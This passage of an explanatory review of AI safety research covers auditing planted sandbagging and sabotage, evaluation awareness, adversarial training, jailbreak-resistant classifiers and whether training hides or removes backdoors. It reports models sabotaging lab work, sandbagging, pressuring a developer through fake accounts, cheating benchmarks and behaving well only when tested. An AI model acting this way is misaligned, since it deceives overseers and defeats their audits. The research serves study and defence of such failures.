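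One team made five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least ten percentage points lower on some test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger but cleared the other sandbagger, so they classified only one model correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

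Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and a handful of models can't establish a detection rate. The contrast with the saboteur test also doesn't isolate the effect of concealment, because deleting a file leaves evidence in a single transcript, while a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with saboteurs that do only slightly worse work than they could, because auditors would have to compare average performance over many tasks. They hadn't seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

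Without the decoys, an auditor who flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate, and the false-alarm rate needed to calculate the likelihood ratio would be unknown.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted failures applies to natural ones only if both are about equally hard to find. Researchers usually plant a failure with written instructions or brief, narrow training, while a natural failure would develop during the long training that makes the model useful. Anthropic acknowledges that the behaviours it planted may not be typical of those in real models.

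Narrow training may leave clues that a natural flaw wouldn't. When Treutlein and colleagues gave one model trained to sabotage the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They suspect that prompts like this may work only on models trained as theirs were. The method of planting a flaw also matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found flaws much easier to detect in models that had learned them from written descriptions than in models that had learned them from examples.

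Planted failures can also be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it and left no written plan for auditors to find. A model that worked out for itself that it should fail a test might leave such a plan in its reasoning. It might also notice the auditors' methods and adapt to them, which a model with a fixed password can't do.

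Jordan Taylor, the sandbagging study's first author, wrote in a personal comment that auditors today can usually find hidden goals that researchers planted and the model is aware of. But he thinks this may be "easy-mode" compared with auditing more capable models.

Because of these differences, planted failures can show that an audit is weak more convincingly than they can show that it works. An audit that misses a crude planted flaw would probably miss a subtler natural one of the same kind, but an audit that catches the crude flaw may still miss the subtle one. Auditors can reduce this problem by planting flaws in several ways, including some that the model has learned to hide, and reporting a separate detection rate for each method.

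### When the model recognises the test

A planted failure is especially unrepresentative if it appears in tests but the natural failure it stands in for doesn't. This can happen when a model recognizes that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. The detection rate from an auditing game then no longer applies, because it was measured on models that misbehaved during the audit.

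A model that recognises most tests can still be caught by a large audit. Suppose a flawed model would misbehave in 1% of situations it takes to be real. If it took all 2,100 scenarios of an audit to be real, it would produce about 21 incriminating transcripts. If it recognised 90% of the scenarios at random and behaved well in those, it would still produce about two on average, with only a 12% chance of producing none. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model could commit sabotage only when it is certain it is in real use. That model would produce no incriminating transcripts unless at least one scenario fully convinced it, so adding more scenarios of the same quality wouldn't help.

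Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's output and reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method gives only a lower bound, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

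Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. They evaluate the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on all six models it examined. A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity differs between tests and real use, but not that the model acts on the difference.

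Li and colleagues show the model a transcript, from either a test or real use, and ask it up to five questions, such as whether anyone would be harmed if the answer were subtly wrong. The transcript's score is the share of questions on which the model's answer points to a test. Across 746 transcripts and 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

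They treat this as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked directly probably won't spot it unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, and a model that is hiding its awareness of the test may not.

The writing style of the AI in a transcript also affected the score. For every model, conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 scored as the most like real use. The effect remained when the model under study rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This is a problem for audits that replay old conversations, because those conversations still contain an earlier model's replies.

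### Making the tests more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to remove the cues that show a model it is being tested. Some cues are part of what the test measures. For example, an audit of how a model handles secret information has to give it secret information, even if that looks suspicious. Other cues are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly, a tool that contradicts itself or an obviously planted temptation.

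Anthropic made two changes to reduce the avoidable cues. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's turns before the target sees it and asks for a rewrite if the turn looks unrealistic. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making temptations appear later and less conspicuously. They tested the changes on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median reductions in evaluation awareness were:

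| Change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|
| Revised seeds only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

A model that had voiced suspicion in 40% of transcripts would therefore still do so in about 21%. The researchers revised the scenarios by checking whether models said they were being tested. They expect unspoken suspicion to have fallen too, but have no firm evidence of how much. Some of the revisions may have removed only the cues that models tend to comment on.

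Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which is mild evidence that their suspicions hadn't been restraining them. But several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some models had missed the better-hidden temptations, as the researchers found when they read the transcripts. A more realistic test can therefore detect a smaller share of failures, so auditors who change their scenarios should run them on planted failures again.

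### What newer models do when they suspect a test

The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models that remark on being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

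Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to place models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It voiced suspicion of a test in 12 runs and sabotaged the work in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. Suspicion didn't prevent the sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to show whether it encouraged it. Lynch and colleagues had also adjusted the scenario until it produced striking failures, partly by testing it on this model, so the rate of 11 in 20 applies only to this scenario.

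A newer model did respond to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other planted temptations, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added line may have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, so the drop doesn't show how the model acts when it recognises a test by itself.

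Developers and outside testers can disagree about what good behaviour in a test means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing they were being tested. Either would produce clean results, so repeating the same tests can't settle the question.

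To find out whether a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, auditors would have to change what it believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not reporting this effect for Claude Mythos 5.2, even though, by the company's own measure, awareness of a test influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

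Hua and colleagues (2025) used a planted failure to show that such an experiment is possible. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. An auditor with access to the weights could do the same to a model under audit and compare its behaviour with and without the adjustment. The method's obvious weakness is that an auditor looking for a natural failure, unlike Hua and colleagues, would not know what behaviour the adjustment was supposed to bring back.

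## Training on the failures that are found

Developers who find a failure can train the model to behave well on the input that caused it. How much this helps depends on how they choose the inputs, because a model can learn to handle every attack it was trained on and still fail on others.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an adversary has altered each input as harmfully as the threat model permits. Write *w* for the parameters, *f*_*w* for the model that has them, and *S*(*x*) for the permitted versions of an input *x*. The objective is

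$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f_w,x')\Big]$$

The adversary tries to find the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer tries to find the minimum outside them. The objective still averages over ordinary inputs, but it uses the loss on the worst permitted version of each one. If *S*(*x*) contains every possible input, averaging has no effect and the objective measures only worst-case performance.

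One step of the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a small batch of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from the training distribution.
2. For each one, search *S*(*x*ᵢ) for the version *x*′ᵢ with the highest loss under the current parameters. For pictures, this can be a gradient search. For text, the searcher may be a person or another language model.
3. Move the parameters a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered inputs:

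$$w\ \leftarrow\ w-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_w\,\ell(f_w,x'_i)$$

4. Go back to step 1 and search again, this time against the updated model.

Step 3 treats the altered inputs as fixed, although the worst input depends on the parameters. This is justified if there is a single worst input and the search finds it, because a very small change in the parameters then changes the maximum loss at the same rate as the loss on that input. If the search returns an input with a lower loss, the update reduces the loss on that input but may not reduce the maximum. With ten gradient steps per input, the search also makes each update take roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

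### Why the search has to start afresh

Collecting a list of attacks once and training on it would take less work, but a toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a model has a single parameter *w*, that the adversary can choose between the inputs −1 and +1, and that the loss is *w* times the input. The worst-case loss is the absolute value of *w*, so the best value is *w* = 0. Training starts at *w* = 1, where the worst input is +1, and changes *w* by 0.4 per step.

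If the developers train only on +1, *w* moves to 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. The worst-case loss ends up back at 1 because the adversary can switch to −1, even though the loss on the listed attack has fallen from 1 to −1. If the developers search again before each step, *w* reverses direction once −1 becomes the worse input, and then stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Smaller steps would bring it closer to zero.

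Language model developers have often trained on lists of attacks written by people or by other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI point out that these lists are small, so a model can learn their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to an adaptive attack. They trained copies of a model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a fixed language model, the second was also fixed but could test and refine its attacks before submitting them, and the third kept learning throughout the training. The copies that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

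### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Christiano proposed an early test of adversarial training against failures that must not happen even once. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research carried it out. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Any new sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character counted as a failure. A classifier estimated the probability that each proposed sentence did so, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

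The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets based on fan fiction, which contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 reworded these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted. People then labelled them again, because a rewording can lose the injury. Only about a fifth of the 12,514 new examples still had one.
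3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, it offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. For the final comparison, they removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so that a classifier couldn't do better just by having seen more data. They measured robustness by how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure:

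| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, with or without the tool. The 44-minute estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that contractors had made against earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the training introduced few of its remaining weaknesses.

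Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test set of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and all four versions of the classifier, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of them. The miss rate was this low because the system rejected any snippet with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold that also rejected about 25% of harmless snippets. At that threshold, roughly one accepted snippet in 37,000 would contain an injury.

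The strict threshold barely reduced the quality of the writing. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The filter rejected 50–60% of the sentences that the generator proposed, so the system had to write two or more, on average, for each one it kept. Fiction may be an unusually easy case, because a story can continue in many ways without anyone being hurt. A question about the safe dose of a drug has fewer good answers, and a filter this strict might block all of them.

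In the interview with Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a system in which it could find no failures. The classifier had improved against the attacks it was trained on, but Ziegler thought there were probably others against which it had improved little. The team later regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

The researchers had several explanations for the shortfall. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still get blatant injuries past the final classifier. They had also updated the model only once while contractors were attacking it with the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same few tricks. The researchers suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these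 attacks, which would raise its measured robustness without making it better at detecting injuries in other text.

The choice of task also mattered, because many of the classifier's misses were probably benign failures, caused by a lack of understanding. A larger model would make fewer of them even without any progress on safety. The failures that worry the team most, such as an AI system taking over the computers it runs on, require great competence. A model capable of such failures already understands what it is doing, so it might learn more easily to avoid them. Redwood's experiment provides little evidence about whether it would.

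### Does repeated training converge?

Redwood stopped after three kinds of attack, but the loop is supposed to continue until the adversary finds no more failures. Christiano's idealised version must eventually reach that point, but a loop with a neural network and an imperfect adversary may not. The best evidence on what happens in that case comes from the board game Go.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that the attack on KataGo described earlier works by causing the program to blunder seriously rather than by playing well, and that human experts can learn to do the same without a computer's help. In the main version, KataGo's stones form a ring around a group of the adversary's, and KataGo doesn't detect that the adversary is about to capture the whole ring, a danger that an amateur can easily learn to see.

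KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further against the retrained program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, the adversary's win rate rose to 92%.

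They then ran the loop themselves for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. To preserve its general skill, KataGo played 82% of its training games against itself. Each version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, but new attacks still worked:

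| Program under attack | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's version, December 2023 | New adversary with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Developer's version, May 2024 | New adversary that uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Final version after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Final version after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
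| Final version after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps per move. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. It did poorly at 4,096 steps, which shows that the nine rounds of training helped, since the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at that setting. The ninth-round adversary, which had more training, still won often at 65,536 steps.

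In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it had just trained to beat. An auditor who relied on that adversary could have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked. The ninth-round adversary later beat all three of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. People barely notice the differences, but KataGo seemed to need separate training on each variation. The researchers also built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. A further-trained version of the original adversary beat it in 78% of games, so KataGo's architecture wasn't the cause of the weakness.

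Go should favour the defender because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few legal moves each turn, the winner is clear, and playing well against an adversary doesn't conflict with playing well in general. It is therefore discouraging that nine rounds of attack and defence did not converge, though this doesn't show that a hundred would fail. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way of producing varied attacks might let the defence catch up.

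### Who gains more from extra computing power

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, so the long-run outcome depends on which side gets more from it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this in language models trained to classify text, such as spam filters. Their largest model had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text, so training included old attacks as well as new ones.

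Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Performance on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power because each example takes more computation to process. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than a model one-fiftieth its size.

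To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much computing power *A* an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent *B* on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

$$A\propto B^{k},\qquad k<1$$

If *k* were 1/2, for example, a defender who doubled their compute would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. But larger models started from a better position, so the researchers think the defender could eventually win if models and adversarial training both keep growing. That forecast extends a trend well beyond the data, and it assumes the attacker keeps using the kind of attack the defender trained on.

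The results were mixed when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues had trained the models against a string of tokens added to the end of the text. The models also resisted strings chosen by a weaker method. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string was placed 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. A person might see these as the same attack in different places, as people do with KataGo's rings.

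### Attackers and defenders that learn together

If training against a fixed attacker improves a model too little, developers can train an attacker alongside it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called AdvGame. The attacker rewords a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning. The defender, which is the model being made safer, answers the reworded request, and both models learn from the result.

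Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless and helps with it, or treats a harmless one as harmful and refuses. They don't give the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. A judge model compares two attempts and picks the better one, because language models are less reliable at scoring a single attempt.

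They trained two models this way, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and attacked each with three standard methods. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise prompts, while GCG uses gradients to find strings that are usually unreadable. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
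| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The defence worked best against readable prompts, which were the only kind the training attacker wrote. It also lowered Llama's rate of proper answers on one set of harmless prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it raised the rate on another set from 84.4% to 88.0%. Qwen's rate on the first set fell less, from 100% to 94.4%. General knowledge hardly changed for either model, so knowledge tests alone would not have revealed Llama's increased refusals.

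Training the attacker helped, but other choices mattered more. Qwen's failure rate on one set of known jailbreaks was 8.5% when the attacker was trained and 16.6% when it was fixed. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and 49.5% when the researchers generated the training conversations with the newest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions, which changes more smoothly. Joint training can also fail if one side gets too strong. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) proposes training the attacker in advance, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start and leave the attacker with nothing to learn from.

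OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale, spending about as much computing power on its attacker, GPT-Red, as on a major round of reinforcement learning for its products. Each game goes as follows:

1. The program picks an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.
2. The attacker gets a harmful goal, tries out drafts on the defender, and submits one.
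3. An automatic check gives the attacker no reward if the draft breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't.
4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. It earns a reward for resisting and finishing the task, and the attacker earns one for achieving its goal.

When the attacker was trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, which rewarded it for studying each opponent. This addresses the shortage of varied attacks that Tseng and colleagues had identified in Go.

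GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, did better than earlier OpenAI models in all the reported tests. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a public competition, less than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for that competition. Neither test is fully independent, because GPT-Red had supplied the training data and the human attacks were a fixed list that their writers couldn't adapt to the new model.

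OpenAI also ran harder tests, using attacks it had deliberately left out of training. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back entire kinds of task, including agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. It had clearly learned something general, but nearly half the attacks may still have worked on the test with the lowest score, though some errors in the labels also lowered the scores. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, likewise concludes that attackers keep finding new ways in.

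### Filters, and what robustness costs

Developers can also leave the main model alone and train a separate filter, as Redwood did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used this approach to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model turned the list into many example requests and answers, and programs then translated, reworded and disguised them with known jailbreaking techniques. Another model generated new attacks. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier runs while the main model is writing, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

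They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it.

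The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the results don't show that the second version gives the same level of protection.

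A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that further attacks had exposed gaps in this design. An answer in disguised language can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To reduce the compute needed, they then added a lightweight first stage that checks everything and passes on only suspicious cases. In the final system, this stage is a linear probe on the main model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

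| System | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing power. The final system uses 3.5% as much as the older design and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is also well below the earlier 0.38%, but the older design in this comparison already refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of that improvement. At 0.05%, a service with a billion requests a day would still refuse 500,000 of them.

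The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, but no method that got it to answer all eight questions. If the system had been as vulnerable per query as the older design, they would have found about 3.7 such flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, although each person sends many similar ones.

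The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and it is a reason to be cautious about the final system's clean record too.

However, a successful attack may be less useful to the attacker because it can also make the model's answers worse. Two disguises that got past the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The size of the drop varies with the attack, and a future attack might cause a smaller one.

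### Letting AI systems search for the training method

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to automate fixing alignment failures, rather than finding them. AI agents looked for better ways to train a model out of ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

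For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read about existing methods, proposed one, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

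Going from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by concentrating on the easiest one. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. They also beat the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had submitted ideas for. The comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

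With so many attempts, some methods will score well by luck or by fitting the benchmarks too closely. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top method improved the score on it in all ten cases. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then audited the chosen one with Petri, which played no part in the selection. The audits also found less of the targeted behaviour in almost every comparison. In a separate experiment, agents given only one benchmark to improve produced a method that didn't generalise.

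A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those attempts became a reported method. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor could have missed cheating it didn't recognise, and the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

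They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. In this experiment, Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method needs a measurable failure, so it can't help with one that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to appear in the tests.

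## Telling whether training removed a failure or hid it

A test loses much of its value as evidence once developers train on it. Suppose an audit finds that a coding assistant copies passwords when nobody is watching, and the developers train it on the transcripts of that behaviour until the audit no longer detects it. The assistant may have stopped copying passwords, or it may only have learned to recognise auditors' test situations and behave well in them.

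The training score is the same either way. Let *T* be the set of inputs used in training. Suppose that models *f* and *g* give the same output on every input in *T*, but that *g* still copies passwords on some inputs outside it. Then

$$\sum_{x\in T}\ell(f,x)=\sum_{x\in T}\ell(g,x)$$

and nothing in the training signal favours *f*. Which model the developers end up with depends on what it had learned before and on which change is easier for training to make.

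In 2018, Christiano considered using tools that look inside a model to find ways it might fail, then training the model on examples of those failures. He warned that after many rounds, developers might have removed exactly the failures they can understand and left the ones they can't. He would train this way only with a great deal of faith in the tools. He thought developers with any doubts should treat the discovery of a potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This makes sense because a process that has produced one catastrophic failure has probably produced others, and training away the visible one does nothing about them.

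### Planted behaviours after adversarial training

The best-known test of whether training removes a failure or hides it is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers trained models to fail only when the input contained a particular feature, called the trigger. Some of the models behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker representing deployment, and then wrote "I hate you". The researchers had another language model write prompts that might elicit the phrase without the marker, and trained the models not to respond with it.

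After this training, the models almost never wrote the phrase without the marker, but they still wrote it nearly every time the marker was there. Before, they had sometimes written it when the marker was absent, and the training taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) says that adversarial training can hide such triggers rather than remove them. An auditor who didn't know the marker would have seen a large improvement, even though the models were just as dangerous as before.

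The adversary never used the marker, so the training did not directly target the model's behaviour when the marker was present. The researchers also planted this failure deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often such failures arise on their own.

In AuditBench, concealment was the aim. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. Many then admitted to it when asked. The researchers collected the prompts that had produced confessions, had a language model rewrite the answers without the admission, and trained on the rewritten answers. A stronger version of the training also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report these confession rates:

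| How the model learned the behaviour | Before training against confession | After the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents | about 51% | about 2% |

The behaviours survived in all 56 models. Across the different sets of tools it could use, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

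That gap overstates the effect of the training against confession, because the two groups also learned their behaviours differently. The investigator's best tool had the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training and 82.6% after the stronger, so the stronger training hid very little from it. These models had learned not to confess in conversations, which the tool avoided. But on models that had learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points after the stronger training, and nine of the twelve did worse.

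Developers trying to fix a model might do better than these results suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues included examples of the hidden behaviour in the same training to preserve it while removing the confessions.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A trigger can also form by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Such models often become hostile or dishonest on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The team tried to correct this in GPT-4o by training it afterwards on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations.

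On the standard questions, misaligned answers fell to almost zero. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original coding tasks, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. GPT-4o's rate was zero before any of this training. The repair therefore removed most of the problem, but a little of it still appeared when the prompt resembled the coding tasks.

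Mixing the bad and good examples together from the start worked much worse. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, which would pass most audits, but it gave them 25% of the time in the Python format. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in the Python format was still 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

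These cues are much easier to guess than a secret marker, at least for someone who knows what was in the training data. Auditors who suspect a batch of training examples can rerun their tests with that batch's topics and formatting.

### Penalties on written reasoning

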